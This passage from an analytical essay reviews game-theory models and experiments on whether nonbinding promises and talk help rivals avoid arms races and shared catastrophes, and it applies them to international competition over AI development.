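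Both firms know that investing would cost the second firm 90. Only the first firm knows its own cost, which is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5. At a cost of 110 it will never invest. The second firm gains 10 if both invest and loses 90 if it invests alone, so it can expect at most 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10 from investing. Without talk, neither firm invests, even when both have low costs.

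The first firm can now announce its cost. The second firm will invest if it believes an announcement of low cost. A first firm with a high cost will not invest, whatever it announces. The table shows what it gets from each announcement.

| | Admits high cost | Claims low cost |
|---|---|---|
| **x = −1** | 0 | −1 |
| **x = 1** | 0 | 1 |

When x is −1, the high-cost firm prefers to be honest, so the second firm can believe its announcement and two low-cost firms invest together. When x is 1, the high-cost firm lies, so an announcement of low cost carries no information and neither firm invests. Raising x from −1 to 1 therefore prevents joint investment, even though it makes joint investment better for both firms.

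Baliga and Morris prove that no equilibrium involves any communication if only the speaker has private information, the hearer has just two possible actions, and every type of speaker always prefers the same one. In this setting, Aumann was right that a promise fails if a speaker who means to break it would also like the hearer to believe it. Whether a message can be credible depends on which action the uncooperative type wants the hearer to take. A low-cost firm could want the other firm to invest and still send a credible message, provided that a high-cost firm did not want that investment. The result is discouraging for an AI race, because a government set on racing whatever its rival did would usually want the rival to slow down, so it too would promise restraint.

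Baliga and Morris concede that when everyone knows the payoffs, evolutionary models and experiments seem to support Farrell. They also show that their negative result is hard to extend, because some information can get through if the hearer has more than two actions, if the two sides' secrets are correlated, or if both sides speak.

Their example with two speakers keeps x at 1 but gives each firm a cost of 10, 90 or 110, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. In one equilibrium, a firm with the middle cost says so, while low-cost and high-cost firms both say "not the middle". Two middle-cost firms then recognise each other and invest, which they would never do without talk, because each needs to be 90 per cent sure that the other will invest. If both firms say "not the middle", each has a 3/4 chance of facing a low-cost partner, which is enough for a low-cost firm to invest. A high-cost firm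 also says "not the middle", because this gives it a 1/2 chance that the other invests, compared with 1/3 if it claimed a middle cost. Firms of every type report honestly because, although they all want the other firm to invest, they prefer different gambles on whether it will.

### Promises in laboratory stag hunts

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, tested a stag hunt in which the safe option earned a player 800 points whatever the other did, while the risky option earned 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. When subjects could not communicate, no pairs both chose the risky option in the last 11 of 22 rounds. When one member of each pair could announce an intention, 53 per cent of pairs did, and when both could, 90 per cent did. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, interprets the messages as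 reassurance for players who could already see which outcome was best but were afraid of choosing the risky option alone.

This game does not test Aumann's objection directly, because a player who takes the safe option has no reason to care what the other does and so gains nothing from a false promise. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, compared it with a game in which that player does gain. In the second game, joint cooperation still paid 1,000, but a defector got 900 if the other cooperated and 700 if the other defected, which is the same order as Aumann's payoffs. For the main comparison, they recruited 160 people at the University of Manchester, who played ten rounds, each against a different opponent. In the sessions with talk, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer, and they knew from the instructions that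 they were free to choose something else.

Charness ran a similar test in Barcelona in which only one member of each pair sent written messages. His study had 252 participants across all treatments. The table shows the share of pairs in which both players cooperated.

| Experiment | Who speaks | Does a defector gain if the other cooperates? | Without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | One player | No | 0% | 53% |
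| Cooper and colleagues | Both | No | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | Both | No | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | Both | Yes | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | One player | Yes | 16% | 86% |

In Manchester, the subjects promised to cooperate about equally often in both games, in more than 80 per cent of their announcements. When both players had promised, both cooperated in 137 of 148 cases (93 per cent) in the game with a safe option, but in only 32 of 130 (25 per cent) in Aumann's type of game. Talk may even have cost players money in Aumann's type of game. With talk, the share of pairs in which one player cooperated and the other defected rose from 27 to 47 per cent, and the reported outcomes imply that the average payoff fell slightly, from about 649 points a round to 638.

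Cooperating is also riskier in the second Manchester game. It is the better choice only if the other player is more than 87.5 per cent likely to cooperate, compared with 80 per cent in the first game. This difference probably explains little of the gap, since people behaved similarly in the two games when they couldn't talk. Charness also varied this threshold, between 67 and 87.5 per cent, and found that changing it made almost no difference once people could send messages.

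The conflict between the Manchester and Barcelona results is harder to explain. Charness repeated his procedure with the exact payoffs Clark and colleagues had used, and both players still cooperated in 84 per cent of pairs. He suggests that a handwritten promise may be more believable than a computer message, that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, or that the two groups of students expected different things of their partners. Talk increased cooperation in both cities, so Aumann's claim that promises in such a game convey nothing is too strong as a description of how people behave. But the Manchester results show that the temptation he identified can ruin most agreements.

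Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing by having speakers record their choice of action before writing the message. The hearers knew this. The speakers still promised cooperation 82 per cent of the time, but both players cooperated in only 38 per cent of pairs. Of the six groups of subjects, two cooperated almost always, two soon stopped cooperating and two remained mixed. By the most cautious statistical test, these results were indistinguishable from those without messages. Standard theory gives no reason for the order to matter, but this order seems to have made hearers think about why the speaker wanted them to cooperate. A rival may be just as suspicious of a government's promise of restraint if it knows that the government has already ordered the computer chips for its next large AI system.

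Fully credible promises do not guarantee a good result either. Clark and colleagues tried a third game in which a defector wanted the other player to defect too, so that promises passed both of Farrell and Rabin's tests. Joint defection paid 900, compared with 1,000 for joint cooperation. Only about half of the announcements were promises to cooperate, and many subjects used their messages to agree on joint defection, the safer outcome.

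### Talk in social dilemmas

Researchers call the prisoner's dilemma and its versions for larger groups social dilemmas. In theory, talk makes no difference in them if people care only about their own payoffs and meet once. Charness's subjects behaved much as the theory predicts when they played a prisoner's dilemma for comparison. Speakers promised to cooperate 79 per cent of the time, but both players cooperated in only 2 per cent of pairs.

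That result is unusual. In 1995 David Sally pooled 35 years of social dilemma experiments and found that the chance to communicate significantly increased cooperation. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates and found an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. A standard deviation measures how widely results typically vary around their average. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages. Balliet also found that talk helped more in larger groups, and that it made no significant difference whether people talked before a repeated dilemma or during it.

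People may cooperate after talking because they dislike breaking promises. In Farrell and Rabin's joint project, Susan gains one point by slacking, so if she disliked breaking a promise by more than one point, she would work hard once she had promised to. Her promise would then no longer be cheap talk in the strict sense, because it would change her own payoffs. Guilt works slightly differently because it depends on how much Roberto is counting on her, so a conversation that raises his expectations also makes her feel worse about letting him down.

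Talk may also make people feel that they belong to one group and care more about each other's results. By working hard, Susan loses one point and gives Roberto two, whatever he does. If conversation led her to value each of his points at more than half of one of her own, she would work hard even without any promise.

Conversation can also help people judge whom to trust. In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) compared this explanation with two others, promises and reduced social distance, the latter being close to the idea of group feeling. Face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and they attribute about 74 per cent of that increase to subjects judging how cooperative their partner was and acting accordingly. Charness's anonymous notes may have failed in the prisoner's dilemma partly because they gave subjects very little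 to judge their partner by.

These explanations apply poorly to states. Two leaders who meet may form a view of each other's character, but neither decides policy alone, both are practised at managing impressions, and either may soon leave office. An official who feels guilty about misleading a foreign counterpart may feel a stronger duty to their own country. Any group feeling between the two delegations would have to last after they return home. Official statements are also more like written messages than conversation, and two governments are the smallest possible group. Balliet found weaker effects for both written messages and small groups, so the effect between governments is probably at the weaker end of the range.

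Governments have more reason to keep promises than anonymous students do, because they deal with each other repeatedly and a broken promise can damage their reputation with allies and voters. A statement of intent could therefore plausibly help two governments that know they are in a stag hunt. Merely calling on each other to slow down would help less. Clark and colleagues expected "I want you to choose" to have less effect than "I intend to choose" in Aumann's type of game, because players already know that each wants the other to cooperate.

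### Rules that nobody enforces

Sometimes two sides want to coordinate but disagree about how. In the battle of the sexes game, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a boxing match. If both announce their plans at once, each is likely to name their own favourite, which leaves them without a shared plan. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two pedestrians who keep stepping the same way to avoid each other. According to Crawford, pairs in experiments coordinated 41 per cent of the time without talk, 55 per cent when both spoke and 95 per cent when only one did, almost always on the speaker's preferred outcome. One-way messages work better for this kind of disagreement, but two-way messages work better when the problem is fear, as in Cooper and colleagues' stag hunt.

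Rival governments will rarely let the other side do all the talking. They may instead coordinate on a focal point, an outcome that each expects the other to choose because it stands out. Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York without having arranged a place, and the most common answer was Grand Central Station. Farrell and Rabin think focal points are overrated when people can talk, because the most obvious meeting place is often inconvenient. But a focal point can help when talk has produced two conflicting proposals.

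Someone outside the game can also create a focal point. Crawford describes an experiment by John Van Huyck, Ann Gillette and Raymond Battalio in which subjects could not talk to each other but received a public, nonbinding suggestion about which equilibrium to play. When three equilibria were equally good, the suggestion raised coordination from 40 to 98 per cent.

The legal scholar Richard McAdams applied this idea to law in 2000. Suppose two drivers approach a junction, each wanting to go first but wanting even more to avoid a crash. This is a game of chicken with two equilibria, one in which the first driver gives way and one in which the second does. Now suppose the first driver has a give-way sign. Even if no police officer is nearby, she expects the other driver to keep going, so she does best to stop. The other driver expects her to stop, so he does best to continue. The sign works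 because it is public. If only one driver had seen it, or if either doubted that the other had, it would not settle what each should expect. McAdams argued that a rule can affect behaviour without punishment or respect for the law if people already want to coordinate, though he did not deny that both also make people comply.

McAdams and the psychologist Janice Nadler tested this in 2005 with a laboratory game of chicken. A message that singled out one equilibrium led players to reach that outcome more often, even though it favoured one of them and nobody enforced it. This happened even when the subjects could see that a mechanical device had chosen the message at random. A human speaker had a significantly stronger effect than the device only when the experimenters had chosen the speaker on merit.

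An unenforced international rule could work in the same way where both governments mainly want a common answer, such as which office to call about an AI accident or which events to report. It would not by itself produce restraint in a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that expected its rival to obey would still gain by breaking the rule. The rule's content also matters. In the experiment by Van Huyck and his colleagues, people largely ignored suggestions that were bad for both players or unfair to one, and they coordinated on an unfair suggestion only 16 per cent of the time. The unequal outcomes in McAdams and Nadler's game attracted more support, perhaps because a player who refused to give way risked a collision and had no fairer equilibrium to hold out for.

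## How talk can stop or start an arms race driven by fear

Two governments may each prefer that neither builds a new weapon, yet both may build it because neither can be sure the other feels the same. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that even a tiny chance of facing a government determined to arm can make an arms race certain, and that cheap talk can then make it unlikely.

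### How a few hawks make everyone arm

In their model, two sides decide once, at the same moment, whether to arm. Arming costs a side c, and only that side knows its own c. The cost can be political or moral as well as financial, and it is lower for a leader who enjoys the prestige of new weapons. A side that arms alone gains m, and a side that stays unarmed against an armed rival loses d. The payoffs to one side are:

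| | Rival arms | Rival does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm** | −c | m − c |
| **Do not arm** | −d | 0 |

If the rival arms with probability p, arming is worth (1 − p)m − c on average and staying unarmed is worth −pd. A side therefore arms when c is below (1 − p)m + pd.

Suppose c is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, m is 0.05 and d is 1.2. A side with a cost below 0.05 is a true hawk, which arms even if it is sure its rival won't. Only 5 per cent of sides are true hawks, and the rest prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome.

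But each side knows that its rival is a true hawk with probability 0.05. Putting p = 0.05 into the rule gives 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1.2, or about 0.11, so every side with a cost below 0.11 will arm, mostly in self-defence. The chance of facing an armed rival is then at least 11 per cent, which raises the cut-off to 0.17. Repeating the calculation raises it to 0.25, 0.34, 0.44, 0.55, 0.69, 0.84 and then past 1, so every side arms. Without talk, this is the only equilibrium.

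If d is 0.8 instead, the cut-off rises by less each time, from 0.05 to 0.09, 0.12 and 0.14, and it never passes 0.2. Sides with costs above 0.8 now never arm, because arming would cost them more than being unarmed against an armed rival. This reassures sides with slightly lower costs, who in turn reassure others, and in the end only a fifth of sides arm. The outcome is very sensitive to d. A third of sides arm when d is 0.9, half when it is 0.95, and all of them when it reaches 1.

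In Baliga and Sjöström's general test, fear spreads to everyone if, for every possible cost c, the share of sides with costs below c, multiplied by d, is at least c. The gain m does not appear in this condition. When the condition holds, an arms race is certain for any m above zero, even one so small that true hawks are very rare. Fear stops spreading if sides with low costs are scarce enough, or if only one side's cost is unknown. In the example with d at 1.2, a government publicly known to have a cost above 0.11 could stay unarmed, and any rival except a true hawk could then do the same.

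### Who says "hawk" and who says "dove"

Both sides can now speak, at the same time, before they choose whether to arm. Each side wants its rival unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, and Aumann's objection to promises rests on this incentive. We might therefore expect both sides to send the most reassuring message available, in which case neither would learn anything from the other.

A simple code doesn't solve the problem. If sides with low costs said "hawk" and the rest said "dove", a rival who heard "hawk" would be inclined to arm, so the most aggressive sides would rather say "dove". Baliga and Sjöström prove that when the general test for contagion is met, the arms race remains certain under any code that divides sides at a single cost level.

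Their solution uses two dividing lines, which their equations put at costs of about 0.21 and 0.36 in the example where d is 1.2.

| Cost of arming | Share of sides | Message | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.21 ("very tough") | 21% | "Dove" | Arms |
| 0.21 to 0.36 ("fairly tough") | 15% | "Hawk" | Arms unless the rival also says "hawk" |
| Above 0.36 ("normal") | 64% | "Dove" | Arms only if the rival says "hawk" |

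The very tough sides include all the true hawks, which can lie under the scheme. A true hawk that says "dove" finds its rival unarmed 64 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent if it says "hawk", so it says "dove" and arms. The scheme still works because these liars are rare enough for the normal sides to risk trusting them.

To see why a normal side takes that risk, suppose both sides have said "dove". The normal side knows that its rival is either normal or very tough, and the chance that it is very tough is 0.21/(0.21 + 0.64), or about 25 per cent. At that level of risk, the rule for arming gives a cut-off of 0.33. Normal sides all have costs above 0.36, so none of them arms. Fear would ordinarily have led the fairly tough sides to arm next, but they have already identified themselves by saying "hawk", so the chain stops before it reaches the normal sides.

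A fairly tough side says "hawk", even though this usually brings on an arms race, because it cares more than the others about matching what its rival does. A true hawk will arm in any case, so it doesn't need to know its rival's plans. A side that strongly dislikes arming would rather accept some risk of being caught unarmed. A fairly tough side badly wants to avoid both arming against an unarmed rival and being unarmed against an armed one, and saying "hawk" removes the uncertainty about what the rival will do. If the rival says "dove", both arm, each correctly expecting the other to. If the rival also says "hawk", neither arms, because no true hawk ever uses that word.

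The table gives the average payoff from each strategy to three sides with different costs.

| Cost of arming | Say "hawk" | Say "dove" and arm | Say "dove" and trust a rival who says "dove" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.01 | **0.01** | −0.26 |
| 0.30 | **−0.25** | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| 0.80 | −0.68 | −0.77 | **−0.37** |

Every type of side, including the normal ones that very tough rivals sometimes exploit, does best by following the scheme. Each also does better than it would without talk, when it would arm and pay for doing so.

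In this example, talk cuts the chance that both sides arm from 100 per cent to about 30 per cent. That chance falls further if true hawks are rarer. In the table, d stays at 1.2 and only m changes. Here, m is also the share of true hawks.

| True hawks | Both arm | One arms alone | Neither arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 12% | 85% |
| 1% | 12% | 24% | 64% |
| 5% | 30% | 27% | 43% |
| 8% | 42% | 19% | 39% |

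Avoiding an arms race that would otherwise be certain means accepting that one side will sometimes arm alone. No scheme could eliminate these cases, because a true hawk would never agree to reveal that it is one.

Baliga and Sjöström identify historical leaders who resemble each type. Britain sought a pause in battleship building with Germany in 1912, but Germany took a hawkish line and an arms race followed. Hitler agreed in 1935 to limit his navy to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's, without intending to honour the agreement. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases illustrate the types but don't test the theory, because Baliga and Sjöström classified the leaders knowing what they later did. Reagan also fits only loosely, since in the model a side that has said "hawk" holds back only if its rival has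 also said "hawk".

### When the scheme breaks down

True hawks must be rare. With the numbers above, the equations have no solution if true hawks make up more than about 8 per cent of sides. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) explains that nothing can persuade a fearful side to trust a rival that is likely to be a true hawk, but leaves open whether a mediator could help in some of these cases. The gain from arming alone must also be small. If striking first brings a large advantage, the game is probably a prisoner's dilemma, and talk is useless. An AI race would have the same problem if the sides expected the winner to gain lasting dominance.

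Even when the conditions hold, the two sides have to settle on the right equilibrium. If they ignore each other's messages, both arm. They could also use the same code with different dividing lines. With 5 per cent true hawks, a second solution to the equations puts the lines at about 0.06 and 0.49, and both sides then arm about half the time. The model doesn't explain how two hostile governments would come to share a code in which belligerent words from both lead to restraint.

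*Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict* (Khan 2017) tested the model on 160 people, who each played one game against an anonymous opponent. Half of them could first exchange messages in their own words. Talk made aggressive choices less common, as the theory allows. But among people who could not talk, aggression was not significantly more common when the theory predicted that everybody would arm than when it did not. The contagion may require more steps of reasoning than most people take. If so, the experiment does not show that talk reduced aggression by stopping the contagion. Government analysts might reason further ahead than the subjects, and so might be more prone to it.

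In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each side has its own cost, which tells it nothing about its rival's. A deeper objection is that rivals may instead be unsure of a fact that affects them both, such as whether the latest military technology favours attack or defence. Acharya and Ramsay study this case in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (2013). If attack has the advantage, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it doesn't, they are in a stag hunt. Each country has a private estimate of the balance, which may be slightly wrong.

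A country whose estimate clearly favours attack will defect. Suppose another country has a slightly more reassuring estimate, and cooperation is worthwhile only if its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate. It thinks there is an even chance that its rival's estimate is worse than its own. If countries with worse estimates defect, its rival is at most 50 per cent likely to cooperate, so it should defect too. The same reasoning applies to each more reassuring estimate in turn, so nobody ever cooperates. This happens even when both countries are certain that they are in a stag hunt and each is certain that the other knows it, because they are still uncertain at some further level of "I know that you know".

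Talk does not restore cooperation in the versions of this game that Acharya and Ramsay could solve. It fails if only one country speaks, choosing from any finite list of messages. It also fails if both speak, each has two messages, and cooperating with a cooperative rival is only slightly better than exploiting it. They attribute the difference from the 2004 result to the variety of private costs. A true hawk and a fairly tough side weigh the risks of a message differently, so they send different ones. Countries that differ only in their estimates of a shared fact lack this variety. Acharya and Ramsay do not claim that talk always fails in such games, and they say that more research is needed.

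Rivals in AI probably face both kinds of doubt. A government may not know how much its rival wants to race, and both may be unsure how large an advantage a lead in AI would bring. Talk is more likely to ease the first doubt than the second.

These models also describe a single decision. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) analyses a repeated version in which rivals can gradually learn about each other but can also fall into spirals and cycles of conflict.

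### When toughness makes a rival back down

Everything so far assumes that d is larger than m, which makes the two sides' actions strategic complements. If m is larger, they are strategic substitutes, as in the game of chicken. For example, if m is 0.8 and d is 0.05, the cut-off for arming is 0.8 − 0.75p. A side with a cost of 0.5 then arms if it thinks its rival is less than 40 per cent likely to arm, and does not arm if it thinks the chance is higher.

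Fear no longer spreads in the same way, because the possibility of meeting a true hawk makes some sides back down, which emboldens others. With costs again spread evenly between 0 and 1, the process settles at a cut-off of about 0.46. Baliga and Sjöström note in their 2011 article that uncertainty can promote peace here, because it restrains greedy sides that would have armed against a rival they knew to be timid.

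The calming scheme doesn't work in this game. It depends on fairly tough sides wanting to match their rivals, but here a middling side wants to do the opposite of what its rival does. Sides of every type also want to sound determined, because a rival who believed them would back down, so the rival learns little from their threats.

Governments may not know which of the two games they are in. During the Cold War, Western strategists disagreed about whether toughness would make the Soviet Union retreat or become more aggressive. A government that misjudged this could threaten its rival to deter it, but instead frighten it into arming.

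### Provocation by words alone

A third party can also use talk to start a conflict that neither government wants. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist to the arms race game. He lives in country A, and everyone knows he wants A to arm and country B to stay unarmed. He knows A's cost of arming, perhaps because he is a political insider, but he can only make a public statement. A possible example from the paper is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000, which helped set off the second Palestinian uprising.

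In the milder version of the arms race, with m at 0.05 and d at 0.8, each country arms only if its cost of arming is below 0.2 when there is no extremist. With the extremist, there is an equilibrium in which he makes a provocative statement exactly when A's cost is between about 0.38 and 0.65. A government in this range would stay unarmed without the provocation, but will arm if it becomes frightened enough of B.

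B takes the provocation as proof that A is about to arm, so B arms too unless its own cost is above 0.8. A expects this reaction and arms, as B predicted. If A's cost is outside the range, the statement would alarm B without changing what A did, so the extremist would gain nothing and keeps quiet.

His silence is also alarming. Baliga and Sjöström compare it to the dog in a Sherlock Holmes story that gave a clue by not barking. B infers from the silence that A is either so hawkish that it needs no provoking or so peaceful that provoking it would be useless. B can rule out the governments in between, which would have stayed unarmed in the original game, so the remaining mix is more dangerous. After a silence, A arms if its cost is below 0.38 and B if its cost is below 0.44.

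| | Without the extremist | With the extremist |
|---|---|---|
| **Both arm** | 4% | 38% |
| **One arms alone** | 32% | 42% |
| **Neither arms** | 64% | 20% |

Both countries do worse, whatever arming costs them. Even the most hawkish governments in A do worse, because they want weapons, as the extremist does, but would rather face an unarmed rival.

In one equilibrium, the two countries avoid all this by ignoring him. But neither can safely ignore a provocation if the other is going to react to it. A call to stay calm is open to Aumann's objection too. Leaders may also lose support at home if they seem weak. Baliga and Sjöström show that the peaceful equilibrium disappears if the political reward for responding aggressively is large enough and some technical conditions hold.

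A pacifist cannot use the same method to calm the two countries. Because he wants both of them unarmed, he would always choose whichever statement made B less likely to arm, so his statement would carry no information about A. When actions are substitutes, a hawkish extremist is powerless, but a pacifist in A can organise a peace rally to signal that A will back down. This makes A less likely to arm and B more likely to, which benefits B at A's expense.

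Khan's laboratory tests of provocation give the theory little support. In some treatments, more subjects chose the aggressive action when a third party recommended it, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Subjects may have been playing the equilibrium in which everyone ignores the third party. The experiments therefore don't rule out provocation, but they suggest it needs something besides the right payoffs, such as an audience that already expects the other side to react.

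### Peace talks that reward arming

In the 2004 model, talk comes before the decision to arm. But governments often arm before they negotiate, and may do so partly to strengthen their position in the talks. In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2017) study how the prospect of talks affects the decision to arm.

In the model, two sides must divide something worth 1. Each first decides in secret whether to arm. They then make demands, and fight if the demands are incompatible. Suppose arming costs 0.06, war destroys a fifth of the prize, and an armed side beats an unarmed one three times in four. An armed side can then expect 0.6 from fighting an unarmed rival and 0.4 from fighting an armed one.

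In the best equilibrium without talks, two unarmed sides split the prize evenly. An unarmed side gives an armed one 0.6 and keeps 0.4, and two armed sides fight. Arming therefore gains a side 0.1 if its rival is unarmed (0.6 instead of 0.5) and nothing if its rival is armed (0.4 either way). This gain averages 0.06 only if the rival is unarmed 60 per cent of the time. Each side therefore arms with probability 0.4, and war breaks out 16 per cent of the time, when both have armed.

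Now suppose the two sides can talk directly after arming, and that in one case out of ten the talks let two armed sides recognise each other and settle for 0.5 each. If the sides armed as often as before, the risk of war would fall to 14.4 per cent. But the talks make arming slightly more attractive, because two armed sides no longer always fight. Each side now arms 44 per cent of the time, and the risk of war rises to 18 per cent.

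The fear of fighting another armed side had discouraged both sides from arming, and the talks weakened that fear. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that direct talks have this effect whenever they make a given dispute more likely to end peacefully. This holds as long as the cost of arming is neither too high nor too low, war is not too destructive, and an armed side has a large enough advantage.

A mediator can avoid the problem. In the same example, the best possible mediation reduces arming to 36 per cent and the risk of war to 11 per cent. The mediator hears from each side in private and sometimes proposes an even split to an armed side without revealing that its rival is unarmed. The armed side accepts because its rival might be armed too. An unarmed side therefore does better than it would in open talks, while an armed side gets no more than it could have won by fighting, so there is less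 reason to arm. The mediator must also be willing to walk out sometimes when both sides claim to be armed, because otherwise unarmed sides would make the same claim.

These results are purely theoretical, and direct talks do only a little harm in the example. The results also depend on each side hiding whether it has armed. If both sides could see this, they would know what to expect from a war and could agree on a division that left them both better off than fighting.

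## Whether talk helps rivals avoid a shared catastrophe

Rivals in an arms race fear each other's weapons, but some disasters would hurt both sides, whichever caused them. Abrupt climate change is one example, and an AI system that escaped human control could be another. Rivals' shared interest in avoiding such a disaster should make it easier for them to believe each other. Economists who study climate treaties have found that this depends heavily on whether the rivals know how much restraint would prevent the disaster.

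### When everyone knows where the danger begins

Climate negotiations usually resemble a prisoner's dilemma, because a country pays the whole cost of cutting its emissions but shares the benefit with everyone else. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, studied the case where emissions above a certain level set off a catastrophe. He found that if countries know this threshold, and the catastrophe would cost them far more than avoiding it, they are in a coordination game, where their main task is to settle on the better of two equilibria.

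Suppose two states will each lose 100 if disaster strikes. Both know that ten steps of restraint in total will prevent it, and a state loses 12 for each step it takes. If its rival takes five steps, a state does best to take the other five, losing 60 instead of 100. If its rival takes none, the state would have to take all ten and lose 120, so it does best to take none. Both states taking five steps and both taking none are therefore equilibria.

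Talk can help the two states reach the better outcome. If each must either take five steps or do nothing, a state will take all five when it thinks its rival is at least 60 per cent likely to do the same. Aumann's objection to promises has little force here, because a state that does nothing will suffer the disaster whatever its rival does, so it gains nothing by tricking the rival into restraint.

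The states may still disagree about how to divide the ten steps. Any split is an equilibrium as long as neither state takes more than eight, since eight steps lower a state's payoff by 96 and nine lower it by 108. Each state therefore wants to convince the other that it will take only two steps itself. An even split is an obvious focal point, but a state that thinks its rival caused most of the danger may not accept it.

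Barrett says such an agreement can last because "nature herself enforces" it, since a country that breaks it brings the catastrophe on itself. This enforcement fails if the catastrophe is too mild. Suppose each state would lose only 40 in the disaster, and each step also benefits both states by 3, whether or not disaster strikes. If both take five steps, each loses 60 on the steps and gains 30, which leaves it at −30, better than the −40 from doing nothing together. But a state that does nothing while its rival takes five steps ends up at −25, which is better still, so the two are back in a prisoner's dilemma even though they know exactly where the threshold is.

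### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Suppose again that the loss is 100 and there are no side benefits, but that the number of steps needed could be anything from 5 to 15, with every value equally likely. Once the states have taken five steps between them, each further step lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. That is worth 10 to the state that takes the step but costs it 12, so neither state will act, whatever the other has said. Yet each step is also worth 10 to the rival, and both states would gain if they split 15 steps equally, since each would avoid a certain loss of 100 at a cost of 90.

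The table shows what one state gets if it can either take half the steps that would guarantee safety or take none.

| | Rival takes half | Rival takes none |
|---|---|---|
| **10 steps needed: take half** | −60 | −160 |
| **10 steps needed: take none** | −100 | −100 |
| **5 to 15 steps needed: take half** | −90 | −165 |
| **5 to 15 steps needed: take none** | −75 | −100 |

When the threshold is uncertain, a state that does nothing gains 25 from its rival's restraint, because the rival's 7.5 steps may be enough. It now has a reason to promise restraint falsely, and no reason to keep the promise if the rival believes it. Sharing 12 steps equally wouldn't help either, because each state would expect to lose 102, slightly more than if both had done nothing.

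A small change in what the states know can reverse this. A step is worthwhile for the state that takes it only if 100 divided by the width of the range is at least 12, so the range can be at most about 8.3 steps wide. If the states knew that the number was between 6 and 14, a step would save that state 12.5, and seven steps each would be an equilibrium.

Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be has no such effect. If the loss were equally likely to be 50 or 150, a state that cared only about the average loss would act as if it were 100. Warnings that a disaster would be terrible may therefore encourage restraint less than evidence about where the danger begins. A higher estimate of the loss does help if it is high enough, but in this example it would have to rise from 100 to 120.

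With more countries, the catastrophe would have to cost each of them much more before they would avoid it without enforcement. In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries face a threshold of 600 units of emission cuts. If they know this figure, avoiding the catastrophe is an equilibrium once the catastrophe would cost each country 421. If they know only that the threshold is between 590 and 610, that cost must reach 8,703 before they will rule out the catastrophe without enforcement. The cost that would justify ruling it out jointly rises only from 50 to 55. The gap is much smaller for two states, which is mildly encouraging for a race with two leading countries.

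Steps of restraint in AI might be limits on the computing power used to train a system, or on how much of its own development a system may carry out. Nobody knows at what point people would lose control. Two governments could reduce that uncertainty by sharing their test results, but each would be tempted to exaggerate how much restraint was needed. Suppose one government knew that ten steps were enough and persuaded its rival that 15 were needed. The rival would take half of the 15, or 7.5, and the government could quietly take only 2.5 instead of five, at a cost of 30 instead of 60. A cautious rival would want evidence it could check.

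### What groups pledged and what they did

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues studied the problem in a laboratory game for groups of six students. Each student had €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the rest of their money. If it did not, each player had a 90 per cent chance of losing everything they had left. It was an equilibrium for everyone to give €2 every round, which left each player with €20, and another for everyone to give nothing, which left each with €4 on average. The players could not communicate, and only five of the ten groups that faced this risk reached the target.

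Barrett thinks the players failed mainly because they couldn't talk or agree a treaty. In his version, a treaty tells each of the six players to give €20. If one withdrew, the other five would cut their total contributions to €84, leaving the sixth to pay €36 or face the disaster, so nobody would withdraw. This works only if the five can bind themselves to pay exactly €84 before the sixth decides, which takes more than cheap talk.

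*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) tested nonbinding pledges in a version of the game with 240 students in Germany. The chance of losing everything was 50 per cent. A computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In half the groups, it took €12 from three of the players and nothing from the others, so those three entered the fourth round poorer. In some groups, players also announced what they planned to give, after the third round and again after the seventh. The table shows how many groups reached the target.

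| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal starting money** | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| **Unequal starting money** | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Pledges seem to have helped, especially in unequal groups, but each condition had only ten groups, so chance could explain part of the difference. Players mostly did what they had announced. In the second announcement, equal groups pledged an average of €29.60 for the last three rounds and then gave €30.00, while unequal groups pledged €32.60 and gave €31.80.

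Early payments mattered too. In the unequal groups that succeeded, the richer players gave an average of €3.17 in the first round in which they could choose, compared with €2.06 in the groups that failed. These payments were costly and visible to everyone, so talk alone does not explain the groups' success. The players also disagreed about fairness. Ninety per cent of the poorer players thought the richer ones should give more, but only 62 per cent of the richer ones agreed.

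Talk may also keep cooperative people from giving up. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment in which communication helped cooperative players keep investing when their group had fallen behind, but had no effect on committed free riders.

The players in all these games knew the target. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, ran some treatments in which players did not know it. They put 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought gave each member of the group €0.05. Each member lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, knowing that neither was binding.

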